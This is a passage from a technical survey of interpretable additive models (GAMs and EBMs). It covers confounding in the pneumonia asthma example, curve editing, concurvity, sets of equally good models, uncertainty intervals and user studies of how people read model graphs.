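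The first patient had a predicted risk of 93.26%. The four strongest terms counted hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 of them in the last year, 10 in the last six months and 4 in the last three. The next two were for large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug. The second patient had a predicted risk of 92.64%, and the six strongest terms were all for drugs, most of them used to treat cancer, suppress the immune system or relieve the side effects of chemotherapy. The third patient had a typical risk of 8.73%, and no term added more than 0.07 to the log odds.

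These lists are informative but incomplete. Raising the risk of readmission from the average of 8.91% to the first patient's 93.26% multiplies the odds by about 141. The six terms shown for this patient add 1.49 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by only 4.5. The other 4,450 terms account for the remaining factor of about 32. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain a prediction, and estimate that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient.

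Such lists are also a poor way to find errors like the asthma pattern. Asthma lowered the predicted risk, so it would be at the opposite end of the list from the terms Caruana and colleagues printed. A dangerous term may also affect only patients whose explanations nobody reads. Caruana and colleagues reported no repairs to the readmission model.

### Does the graph show what the repair should be?

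To decide whether to admit a patient, a doctor needs to know what would happen without hospital care, but the data show only what happened with the care each patient received. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, compared with 5% of asthmatics who receive intensive care and 20% of asthmatics who don't. If nearly all asthmatics in the data received intensive care, the model will learn an asthma effect of about −0.75 in log odds. Deleting that effect raises an asthmatic's predicted risk from 5% to about 10%, which is still only half the 20% risk without intensive care. The correct effect would be about +0.81, but that number has to come from medical knowledge or an experiment because it can't be found in the graph or the data.

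Caruana and colleagues accept that their models show correlation, not causation. They say a detail in a curve could come from overfitting, correlation with other features, interaction with other features, an unmeasured factor, or a real effect. They also warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the other graphs.

This is why leaving asthma out of the data doesn't solve the problem. Features that often occur together with it, such as wheezing, could take over part of its apparent protective effect, where it would be harder to recognize. *Hybrid additive modeling with partial dependence for supervised regression* (2023) includes a linear example that shows how large this distortion can be. The outcome is −0.5x₀ + x₁ plus noise, x₀ has a variance of 2, and the covariance of the two features is 2.25. If x₁ is missing from the regression, the expected slope for x₀ is

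−0.5 + (2.25/2) × 1 = 0.625,

which has the wrong sign.

Caruana therefore advises modellers to keep suspect features during training, let the model become "as biased as it can be", and only then delete or edit the terms. In the linear example, a regression on both features gives average slopes of 1 for x₁ and −0.5 for the other feature. Deleting the x₁ term after training leaves the other slope at −0.5.

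The advice works less well if training has not separated the features. In the earlier ten-case example, boosting that stopped too soon assigned part of A's effect to the irrelevant feature B. Deleting A's curve would then leave the part assigned to B in the model. Any heat map that includes the deleted feature also needs checking, because it can contain part of that feature's own effect.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give a reason to leave some features out of a model. When a model is trained on a proxy for the outcome of interest, excluding a feature can improve predictions of the true outcome if, given the remaining features, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Asthma, which they do not discuss, seems to be such a feature, because it is associated with fewer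 deaths when patients are treated and more danger when they are not.

In one of their tests, two models predicted medical costs as a proxy for medical need. For every size of care programme they considered, a model with 128 predictors of current health identified more high-need patients than one with 150 predictors, which also included past costs and demographics. They did not test Caruana's method of keeping such features during training and deleting their terms afterwards, so the result is evidence only against keeping the features unedited.

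Modelers can also adjust a proxy feature instead of removing it or keeping it unchanged. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) adjusts such features until a statistical test no longer flags them as proxies. For the more predictive features, the adjusted versions kept between 68% and 90% of the originals' gain in AUC.

### Editing curves with GAM Changer

Editing a model used to require programming. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a browser program that lets people change a GAM's curves directly. Users can select part of a curve and drag it up or down, draw a straight line across it, level it or set it to zero. Another tool makes the selected part only rise or only fall, changing it as little as possible.

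The program shows how each edit affects accuracy, overall and for chosen groups, and which other characteristics are common among the affected patients. It also keeps a history in which users can record their reasons and undo changes.

Wang and colleagues, including physicians, used the program on the same pneumonia data. The model gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, so the team raised the end of the age curve to the level of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000, this change affected 28 patients, a disproportionate number of them women, and lowered accuracy by 0.0004, equivalent to two patients. The team also replaced a sudden rise in risk around age 86 with a gradual one starting at 81. They set the asthma effect to zero, but noted that the true effect may be positive and that more experiments are needed.

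A second model used data on 26,564 children to predict which of them would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its predicted risk dipped at temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, which delayed treatment beyond the period the model covered. The team flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate how sick these children were.

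They also raised the risk for very low blood pressure, although many of those readings were probably measurement errors, because the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues note that they might lower the risk instead in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. Such edits reflect a judgement about which mistakes are worse, as well as medical knowledge.

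Seven data scientists then tried the program on a model of loan repayment. They all gave it the highest rating for enjoyment, but they disagreed about what to edit. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, and five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one of them to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another kept the pattern, and another wanted to ask a finance expert first. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues concede that their safeguards cannot rule out harmful or malicious edits. They planned to monitor the sepsis model in a large hospital, because accuracy on past data does not show whether an edit helps patients.

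Programmers can also edit a model in code. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) shows how to remove terms that no longer contribute to an EBM. In its example, 19 terms remained. At least eight of these were heat maps that shared one feature, so even this much smaller model would not be easy to read.

### Pruning a wind-farm controller

In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) used expert judgement to choose a model's terms. European wind farms announce in advance how much power they will supply. They pay for deviations that make the grid harder to balance and earn money for those that make it easier. A neural network trained by trial and error can control a farm's output profitably, but operators rarely use one because they can't explain its decisions.

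Bruninx and colleagues trained an EBM to imitate the network. The full version had a curve for each of the five inputs and a heat map for each of the ten pairs. They then used expert knowledge to choose the terms for a smaller version, with one curve and six heat maps. They tested the controllers in a simulation based on six months of data from a Belgian offshore wind farm. Costs are in euros per megawatt of capacity for each 15-minute period.

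| | Average cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | |
| Simple price rule | 1.47 | 54% |
| Smaller EBM | 0.58 | 82% |
| Full EBM | 0.36 | 89% |
| Neural network | 0.21 | 93% |

The smaller EBM was much cheaper to run than the price rule, but its remaining costs were about 60% higher than those of the full EBM. Bruninx and colleagues describe the difference as the price of interpretability.

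One of the curves they removed made the farm produce more if it was already ahead of its schedule, and less if it was behind. This makes sense when the farm is deliberately holding back power. But a farm can also be ahead or behind because of a bad wind forecast, and the curve would push it further in the same direction whatever the grid needed. They replaced the curve with a heat map that also takes the forecast error into account, but the remaining heat maps for that input could still reproduce the old curve's effect.

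Surprisingly, the controller also cut output more sharply when the estimated price was between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour than when it was even lower. Bruninx and colleagues checked the data and found that the final price was more likely to be negative in this range, possibly because other companies' controllers had not yet reacted. The pattern was therefore real, and an expert who smoothed the curve on sight would have removed it.

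### Classifying images of quantum gases

Low-order models perform poorly on raw pixels, but they can work well if experts first turn the images into meaningful measurements. Spielman and Zwolak (2026), in *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, studied images of extremely cold clouds of atoms. These clouds can contain solitons, which are waves that keep their shape and appear as dark stripes. They wanted to distinguish stripes that cross the whole cloud from partial stripes and vortices. To do this, they fitted a curve to the dip in density and gave an EBM 14 measurements from the fits, such as the dip's depth, width and position.

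Balanced accuracy is the share of each class that a model identifies correctly, averaged over the classes. The EBM reached 92.2%, compared with 87.0% for the best image network. Adding transformed copies of the rare vortex images to the training data raised the EBM's score to 94.3%. The test set had only 27 vortices, so the improvement amounts to correctly identifying about two more of them.

The graphs largely agreed with the physics. The position of the dip hardly mattered, while differences in depth between the top and bottom of the cloud helped identify partial stripes. One asymmetry arose because the researchers had flipped the images during data preparation so that every partial stripe was at the top.

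The EBM had an advantage over the image networks because the labels came from an earlier classifier that used the same kind of measurements as the EBM. It therefore received much of the information that had determined the labels, while the networks had to recover it from the pixels. Spielman and Zwolak also did not tune the networks' settings, and they expect the networks to improve with more labelled images.

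## Do equally accurate models show the same curves?

Two equally accurate models can have very different curves, even when trained on the same data. A first-order model's graphs describe exactly how it computes its score, but when features are correlated, other sets of curves may predict almost as well. The training algorithm can then determine which set a reader sees. The functional ANOVA cannot remove this ambiguity, because it decomposes a single function, and these models are slightly different functions.

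### Two features that nearly coincide

Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity. The first reading, x₁, has mean 0 and variance 1, and the second, x₂, equals x₁ plus an independent deviation with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise with a variance of 1. The model 2x₁ differs from the true function by x₂ − x₁, which has a variance of only 0.01, so it predicts almost as well. More generally, the model (1 + c)x₁ + (1 − c)x₂ has an expected squared error of 1 + 0.01c².

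| Model | Expected squared error | Prediction at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | Prediction at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.00 | 2 | 0 |
| 2x₁ | 1.01 | 2 | 2 |
| 2x₂ | 1.01 | 2 | −2 |
| 3x₁ − x₂ | 1.04 | 2 | 4 |

A reader would conclude from the second model's graphs that x₂ has no effect, and from the fourth model's graphs that a higher x₂ lowers the outcome. Each conclusion is true of its model but false of the process that produced the data. The models also give very different predictions if the values of the two features diverge, for example because one instrument breaks.

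Adding data reduces the uncertainty slowly. With 100 cases, a least-squares estimate of the slope for x₂ has a standard error of about 1, so a 95% interval centred on the true slope runs from about −1 to 3. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 10,000 cases. The estimated sum of the two slopes has a standard error of 0.1 with only 100 cases. So 100 cases are enough to show that the features have a combined effect, but not how to divide it between them.

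### Concurvity

Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani introduced the term "concurvity" in 1989 for this problem in additive models. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of a constant c₀ and functions g₁, …, g_d, not all zero, such that

c₀ + g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d) = 0

for every case in the data. Anyone can then add a multiple of these functions to the model's curves without changing a single prediction for those cases. In practice the sum is usually only close to zero, so the change costs a little accuracy.

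If the functions are straight lines, concurvity is multicollinearity, the problem of correlated features in linear regression. But features can be uncorrelated and still have concurvity. For example, if x₁ is normally distributed around zero and x₂ = |x₁|, their correlation is zero, yet a V-shaped curve in x₁ reproduces x₂ exactly.

Concurvity also depends on which curves the algorithm allows. If every patient in the training data has a different weight, a weight curve that can take a separate value at each weight can reproduce any function of age on those data. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about additive models that include a deep network as one component. On a finite sample, the network can be flexible enough to absorb the effects of the other features, so the data do not determine the components.

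Siems and colleagues measure concurvity in a fitted model by calculating the correlation between each pair of terms over the data and averaging the absolute values. The score, which ranges from 0 to 1, describes the fitted curves, not the ambiguity in the data. In the example above, x₁ + x₂ scores 0.995, while 2x₁ has a flat curve for x₂, so there is no correlation to calculate. A low score can mean only that the algorithm chose one of several possible models. A more direct measure of the ambiguity is the share of a curve's variance that functions of the other features can reproduce, which is 99% for a straight line in x₁. The spline package mgcv reports concurvity, but in 2023 Siems and colleagues knew of no software for neural additive models that did.

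Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the ambiguity in 2025 with seven artificial features. The outcome was 2x₁² + x₅³ + 2 sin(x₆) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and x₅ was nearly equal to x₃². A neural additive model that used x₁, x₅ and x₆ had a root mean squared error of 0.528. Replacing x₅ with x₃ raised the error to 0.539, an increase about as large as the variation between random starting points. A reader of the second model would see a strong effect of x₃ and no curve for x₅.

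### Different algorithms, different curves

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of algorithm matters. They fitted first-order GAMs to ten classification datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice, with 457 to 284,807 cases and 6 to 57 features. The table gives the average AUC of the main algorithms and a measure of how widely each model spreads its predictions over the features.

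| Algorithm | How it builds the curves | AUC | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Boosted trees, one feature after another | 0.866 | 20.4 |
| EBM-BF | Boosted trees, always on the most useful feature | 0.862 | 16.2 |
| XGB | XGBoost with one split per tree | 0.866 | 18.8 |
| XGB-L2 | The same, with a random feature for each tree | 0.865 | 21.7 |
| FLAM | Step functions with a penalty on jumps | 0.864 | 17.2 |
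| Spline | Smooth cubic pieces | 0.865 | 19.3 |
| Logistic regression | Straight lines | 0.853 | 19.4 |

To compute feature density, they removed all the curves from a fitted model and put them back one at a time, starting with the one that reduced the error most. The density is the area under the resulting error graph. It is near 0 if the first few curves account for almost all the reduction in error, and near 50 if every curve contributes equally.

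The algorithms' curves differed most strikingly on the COMPAS data, which cover 6,172 defendants and six features. The EBM-BF model showed almost no effect for race, while the spline and FLAM models showed clear effects. For length of stay, FLAM's curve was flat and the spline's rose steeply. The three models had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, and each AUC varied by about 0.015 between random splits of the data, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one model over another. An auditor who saw only the EBM-BF model might conclude that race played no role, although the model may have captured the effect of race through correlated features.

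Models that concentrate on a few features can also predict worse for small groups. A feature that matters for 1% of people hardly changes the average error, so an algorithm that always works on the most useful feature rarely gets to it. On census income data, EBM-BF's loss (a measure of error in the predicted probabilities) was 5.3% higher than the EBM's overall, but 19.1% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other". Removing race from the EBM raised the loss by 0.15% overall, but by 5.6% for the 311 American Indian and Alaska Native people.

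The evidence from COMPAS is weaker. EBM-BF's loss was 0.5% higher overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, but 2.3% lower for Native Americans. There were only 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants. With 15% of cases held out for testing, each test set would include about five Asian defendants and two Native Americans.

### Are tree-based GAMs more trustworthy?

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs, partly because they can represent sudden changes. In data on 24,508 intensive care patients, doctors had often not measured healthier patients' PF ratio, which indicates how well the lungs transfer oxygen to the blood. The missing values had been filled in with the average, 332. The EBM and FLAM curves dropped sharply at 332, while the spline curve was distorted between 300 and 600. The EBM's risk curve for systolic blood pressure also dipped near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang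 and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above these thresholds.

A second experiment casts some doubt on that explanation. It used the features of six real datasets, but with new outcomes generated from models whose curves were known. Even when the true blood pressure curve was a smooth spline, the EBM and XGB models had a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. Trees can therefore produce sudden changes at two of the three suspected thresholds even when the true curve has none.

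This experiment also measured how closely each algorithm recovered the true curves. Algorithms tended to do best when the data came from a model of their own kind, so Chang and colleagues compared their worst scores across five kinds of true model. On a scale from 0 to 100, these worst scores averaged 53.8 for FLAM, 52.2 for XGB, 38.1 for the EBM and 35.1 for the spline. XGB's result supports boosted trees, but the EBM, which also uses them, did only slightly better than the spline and clearly worse than FLAM, which isn't tree-based.

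Their overall ranking adds up each algorithm's ranks on six properties, and lower totals are better. The EBM scored 12.5, XGB 13, FLAM 17 and the spline 22. The EBM's lead depends on treating high feature density as desirable. Without that property, XGB scores 9, the EBM 11.5 and FLAM 12. If we also leave out anomaly detection, which is based on a few examples, FLAM moves ahead of the EBM.

Chang and colleagues also left out the small datasets on which smoothing may help most, and they tested EBMs that predate the greedy steps of 2024. Those steps make the software more like EBM-BF, so the study's findings about density and small groups may not hold for the current default settings. Spline models have changed too. The model in *Rethinking GA2Ms* combines cubic splines with linear ones, which can bend sharply, but its benchmark results concern accuracy and don't show whether its curves are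 closer to the truth. For now, an analyst who finds a jump in an EBM should check whether a different kind of GAM also has it.

### Penalizing concurvity

Siems and colleagues try to remove the ambiguity during training by adding λ times their concurvity measure to the prediction error. In one test, the outcome equaled x₁, and x₂ was irrelevant. When the two features were identical, a neural additive model trained without the penalty used both, while one trained with it used only one, which depended on the random starting point. When the correlation was 0.9, the penalized model chose x₁ more often.

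They also trained models of California house prices from 60 random starting points, with and without the penalty. Without it, the contributions of the number of households and the population largely cancelled each other out. The penalty made both contributions small and made the importance of most features vary less between models, but it raised the root mean squared error from about 0.58 to 0.64. For strongly correlated pairs, such as latitude and longitude, the importance scores fell into two clusters, because some models relied on one feature and some on the other. The penalty therefore makes each model easier to read, but the choice between correlated features is still just as arbitrary.

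The penalty can also rule out the correct answer. If the outcome really is x₁ + x₂ and the features nearly coincide, the true terms have a correlation of 0.995, and a strong penalty favours 2x₁ or 2x₂. Zhang and colleagues add that uncorrelated terms can still depend on each other. They applied the penalty to data from the function min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, with a correlation of 0.9 between the features. Stronger penalties made the terms less correlated, but a nonlinear dependence remained, so each feature's separate contribution was still hard to see.

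### Mapping all the good models

Another response is to show users the whole range of good models. The "Rashomon set" is the set of models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the minimum, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise in the data makes such sets large, and that a large set is likely to include simple models. If so, noise makes curves ambiguous and also helps explain why low-order models can be so accurate.

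*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) approximates this set for first-order classification models. Once the bins are fixed, a model is a list of heights, and the error is a bowl-shaped function of those heights. The algorithm looks for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region where the error is, for example, at most 1% above the minimum. In the example with x₁ and x₂, this region is an ellipse about 20 times as long as it is wide. The slope for x₂ can range from 0 to 2, but the sum of the slopes must stay between 1.9 and 2.1.

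With the ellipsoid, an analyst can calculate a feature's lowest and highest importance in any good model. In a diabetes dataset, blood glucose was the most important feature throughout the set of good models. Users can also ask for a curve with a particular shape. The best model's curve for blood pressure had a jump near 60, and in 0.04 seconds the program found a good model whose curve only fell. But because the set contains only models that fit the data well, it may exclude the right repair for a pattern like the asthma effect, where the data are misleading.

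Zhong and colleagues also used the set to investigate a dip near 330 in the PF ratio curve from intensive care data. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had a downward jump there, and some of the others had an upward one. The bin held only about 0.012% of the cases, so the curve's height there hardly affected the error. Chang and colleagues instead attributed a drop at 332 to filled-in values. A bin with so few cases can't contain a large group of patients with filled-in values, so the two papers may be describing different parts of the curve. The share of models with a downward jump, about 70%, depends on the tolerance and on sampling all parts of the ellipsoid equally, so it isn't the probability that the dip is real.

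There are very many ways to choose the bins, each with its own ellipsoid, and Zhong and colleagues leave open how a person could understand them all.

### What uncertainty bands measure

An EBM's error bars show the spread among its bagged models. They can show where a curve depends on a few cases, but they are not automatically confidence intervals. Each model uses 85% of the cases by default, so any two share most of their data. For a simple average, estimates from random 85% samples vary only 42% as much as estimates from new full-size datasets.

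Bagging also repeats any preference built into the algorithm. With two nearly identical features, one algorithm may always divide the effect equally, giving slopes of 1 and 1, while another always uses the first feature, giving 2 and 0. Bagging would give each algorithm narrow bands that exclude the other's slopes. Zhong and colleagues found that EBMs trained on resampled data were often too similar to outline the set of good models.

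Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, replace resampling with a formula. Ordinary boosting adds each new tree to the curve, but their version keeps a running average. After round b, the curve is (b − 1)/b times the old curve plus λ/b times the new tree, where λ is the learning rate. With more rounds, the curve approaches a weighted sum of the training outcomes, and the theory shows that its error is approximately normal in large samples. If the weights at a point x are r₁, …, r_n and the noise has standard deviation σ, the 95% interval is

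estimate ± 1.96 σ √(r₁² + … + r_n²).

Averaging shrinks the curves, so their first algorithm has to scale the estimate and its interval back up. Their second algorithm avoids this by leaving out a feature's own earlier trees when it computes that feature's residuals.

The theory assumes that the true function is additive, that its curves have no sudden jumps, and that the noise has the same variance everywhere. A risk curve with a step at a treatment threshold would violate the second assumption. With a learning rate near 1, the first algorithm also requires functions of different features to be uncorrelated, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge is a strong condition. The second algorithm allows some overlap between features, but the limit for each pair is 1 divided by the number of other features, or about 0.05 with 20 features. The guarantees are therefore harder to obtain as concurvity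 increases.

Fang and colleagues tested the second algorithm on simulated data with 1,000 cases and 5 to 20 features. Its 95% intervals had coverage of 94.5% to 95.1%, compared with 29% to 51% for intervals from 250 resampled EBMs. The new intervals were five to seven times as wide, and the model was less accurate than the EBM. With 20 features, its root mean squared error was 1.00, while the EBM's was 0.58.

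These figures are for the whole model's predictions, not for individual curves. The method had coverage of about 95% on real datasets too, but nobody knows the true function there, so coverage must refer to the observed outcomes. If the simulations also used noisy outcomes, even correct intervals for the underlying function would have missed many of those outcomes, and the comparison would be unfair to resampling. In a separate simulation with four features, the intervals for individual curves also had good coverage. Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes and pairwise terms that share a feature to future work, so the method does not yet apply to models like the GA2M of pneumonia deaths.

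Even a correct band describes only one curve at a time. With 100 cases in the example, the intervals for both slopes include zero, so a reader might conclude that neither feature matters. But the sum of the slopes almost certainly lies between about 1.8 and 2.2. Only a joint description, such as the ellipse, shows that if one slope is small, the other must be large.

### The same problem in full-complexity models

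Random forests and neural networks have this ambiguity too, but it is harder to see because they have no curves to compare. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the Shapley values of tree-based, linear and neural models on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons between models that predicted the same class, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type agreed much more than models of different types. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the predictions, since models that give probabilities of 51% and 99% count as predicting the same class.

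The explanation method can add its own variation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) changed either the random seed for training the model or the one for estimating the Shapley values. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on two small datasets, while estimation did on two larger ones. A first-order GAM avoids the variation from estimation because its curves give the contributions exactly.

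Retraining doesn't always change the explanation. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) trained a deep network 100 times on each of 100 splits of a dataset, changing only the random seed within a split. The explanation method LIME gave a single type of explanation in every split. With Shapley values, a second type appeared in 79 splits, but it never included more than seven of the 100 networks. This experiment tested only the effect of the seed. As with bagged EBMs, a different kind of model or different settings could still lead to another explanation.

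The full set of good models is also much harder to obtain. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that computing this set exactly is generally intractable for a neural network, so it studies only the good models that particular training procedures reach. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) similarly studies models produced by automated machine learning software and compares their partial dependence plots. However, two models with matching plots may still differ in their interactions.

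## How well can people and algorithms answer questions about a fitted model?

A person can see every curve of a GAM and still not know what it will predict, which of its patterns are mistakes or whether anyone should use it. In experiments, skilled readers answered most questions about single graphs correctly, but many overlooked errors visible in the graphs. Algorithms can answer questions that people can't, such as which features are enough to guarantee a prediction. Finding those features takes very little computation for a first-order model stored as tables, but interactions can make it much harder.

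### Reading a graph and predicting the output

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested twelve doctors at a German university hospital. They trained a GA2M to predict deaths in intensive care and chose eight of its graphs, four curves and four heat maps. A ten-minute video introduced the doctors to the model.

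For each graph, the doctors first read off the risk for a given value and then found a value that produced a given risk. They got 91% of these tasks right, which Hegselmann and colleagues consider very weak evidence of interpretability. The doctors also judged 30 yes-or-no statements, such as that a respiratory rate of about 20 breaths per minute goes with the lowest risk, and got 83% right. Guessing would give 50%, so someone who knew about two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would do equally well.

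GAMs did well in comparisons with other kinds of explanation. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, showing them either the graphs of a first-order GAM or SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. The two models were almost equally accurate. People with the GAM answered more of the four multiple-choice questions correctly, felt more confident that they understood the graphs and reported less mental effort. The plots differed in design and in the type of model behind them, so additivity may not be the reason. *NODE-GAM* (2021) cites a 2019 study by Tan and colleagues in which users discovered more patterns with a GAM than with a decision tree.

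Predicting how the output will change is harder than reading one height. *COGAM* (Abdul et al., 2020) tested this with 398 online participants and a model of Boston house prices. Each participant saw one of three displays: a linear model with a weight for each feature, a GAM, or a mixture with fewer and smoother curves. Participants used the display to estimate how much the price would change if a feature moved from one value to another. Their errors were smallest with the GAM and largest with the linear model. With a curve, they only had to compare two heights, but with a weight they had to multiply it by the change in the feature, and one participant complained about having to do "a large portion of the math".

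But people took longer to study the GAM, and they redrew its relationships from memory less accurately than those of the other two displays. The participants were also unusually good at reading graphs. Of the 1,858 people who started, only about a fifth passed the screening test.

### Jagged curves take more effort

Abdul and colleagues measured a curve's complexity by its "visual chunks", the sections between turning points. A curve with three turning points has four chunks. In a separate experiment with 305 people and 27 displays, people took longer to read displays with more curves. But for a fixed number of curves, reading times were slightly shorter when there were more chunks. The number of chunks per curve hardly varied, so this experiment could not show how much time extra turns add.

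*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) varied the shapes much more. The researchers selected 144 curves from three kinds of GAM fitted to 20 datasets, and removed the labels so that only the shapes mattered. The 57 participants rated the mental effort of reading the curves on a scale from 1 to 9. The number of peaks and troughs explained 86.4% of the variance in the curves' average ratings. Each average combined at least 12 ratings, so this number would predict one person's rating less well. The ratings also measured perceived effort, and a person can misunderstand a curve that they find easy to read.

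The doctors in Münster had the same difficulty. Seven of their comments were about risks that fluctuated with small changes in a feature. This is a reason to prefer the smoothest of several equally accurate GAMs, unless the jumps are real. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) suggests adapting the choice to the individual user.

### Finding errors

Before their survey, Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with census data on incomes. Six used the GAM and five used SHAP. The researchers had planted several common problems in the data. For example, they replaced the age of 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000 with 38, the average age, which produced a spike in the predictions at 38. They asked questions that gave the participants a chance to notice each problem, and counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as a success.

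| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Ages replaced with the average | 4 of 11 |
| The same type of employer under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features with the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours in arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, perhaps out of date | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

The question about old data nearly stated the problem, since people were asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work. The first four problems required people to notice something odd for themselves, and they did so in only 11 of 44 opportunities. One GAM user saw the spike at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The two groups, one of five people and one of six, were too small to show whether the GAM helped more than SHAP.

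People who notice a strange pattern may also disagree about what to do with it. Four of the eight graphs that Hegselmann and colleagues chose contradicted medical knowledge. The doctors read these about as accurately as the others, but their agreement about which graphs to keep in the model was only 0.01, on a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Some doctors kept many graphs and intended to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only those that matched what they knew. The GA2M a hospital ends up with may therefore depend on which doctor it asks to approve the model.

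### Trusting the model

In the survey, Kaur and colleagues showed manipulated displays to about half of the participants. They rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw these displays were less confident that the model was reasonable, and GAM users became more sceptical than SHAP users. Yet people who saw the manipulated displays were no more likely to mention a suspicion than those who saw the correct ones, and they rated the model about as ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds of the participants gave a favourable rating.

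Many participants approved a model whose graphs they could not explain. Among GAM and SHAP users combined, only 1.9% accurately described the vertical axis of the graphs for single features, and 47.6% misunderstood it completely. A reader can see which of two points is higher without knowing that the heights are in log odds, but needs to know this to work out a predicted probability.

Participants with more experience of machine learning read the graphs more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and it can't show that better reading makes people more cautious. But it fits their observation that many participants relied simply on the fact that the graphs existed or that the software was popular. Several of the researchers had developed the GAM software, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate its problems.

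The doctors were also confident that they understood the graphs. Their median answer was "certain", although they misjudged about one statement in six. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that a GAM can be clear to machine learning specialists but opaque to medical professionals. The studies by Kaur and colleagues and by Hegselmann and colleagues can't confirm this difference, because they used different graphs and questions.

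### Does interaction order make a difference to readers?

Of these studies, only the one by Hegselmann and colleagues compared functions of one variable with functions of two. They found no large difference between curves and heat maps. The doctors had the most trouble reading values from the curves for features that measured how much a vital sign had fluctuated over 48 hours. An unfamiliar feature may therefore make a plot harder to read than a second variable does.

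The comparison has several weaknesses. Each graph had its own set of statements, and the sets may not have been equally difficult. The researchers also looked for graphs with clear medical content, and in doing so found that heat maps were often harder to interpret, with many showing only a faint pattern.

More importantly, every question was about a single graph, so the doctors never had to combine a feature's curve with its heat maps to find its full effect. The study shows that doctors can read the individual terms of a GA2M, but not that they can work out how the model's prediction changes when a feature changes.

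None of these studies compared whole models of different interaction orders. A suitable experiment would train models of orders one, two and three on the same data and ask the same questions about each, such as how much the predicted risk would change if a given patient were ten years older, and for which patients that change would be a decrease. It would also have to vary the number of graphs independently of the order, since 20 curves may be harder to use than five curves and two heat maps.

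In Münster, Hegselmann and colleagues limited their model to 34 features and 34 heat maps so that doctors could review it in a reasonable time. Its AUC was 0.850, compared with 0.872 for a GA2M with 714 features, which could have had more than 250,000 heat maps.

What people need to know also depends on their purpose. A curve that is adequate for a presentation may be too simple for an audit. In *Gamut* (2019), professional data scientists explored GAMs with an interactive program. They had different reasons for interpreting a model, and often had to balance simplicity against completeness when explaining it to others.

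### Questions about every possible input

Some questions concern so many combinations of values that even a careful reader needs a computer. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) studied how quickly the computing time grows for several of them:

- What is the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take?
- What is the smallest number of features that someone would have to change to reverse the prediction?
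- Is a feature redundant, so that changing it never alters any prediction?
- What is each feature's Shapley value?

Computer scientists classify problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square. Problems with such an algorithm count as easy, though a high power can still make it slow in practice. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

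The related class coNP contains problems for which a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Solving a counting problem means finding how many solutions exist, not just whether one exists. The hardest counting problems, called #P-complete, are thought to be harder still.

### Why a first-order model can give quick guarantees

Suppose a first-order model raises an alarm when a patient's score is at least 0. Its constant is −1.0, and the table gives the other terms for one patient.

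| Feature | Height for this patient | Lowest point of the curve | Possible drop |
|---|---|---|---|
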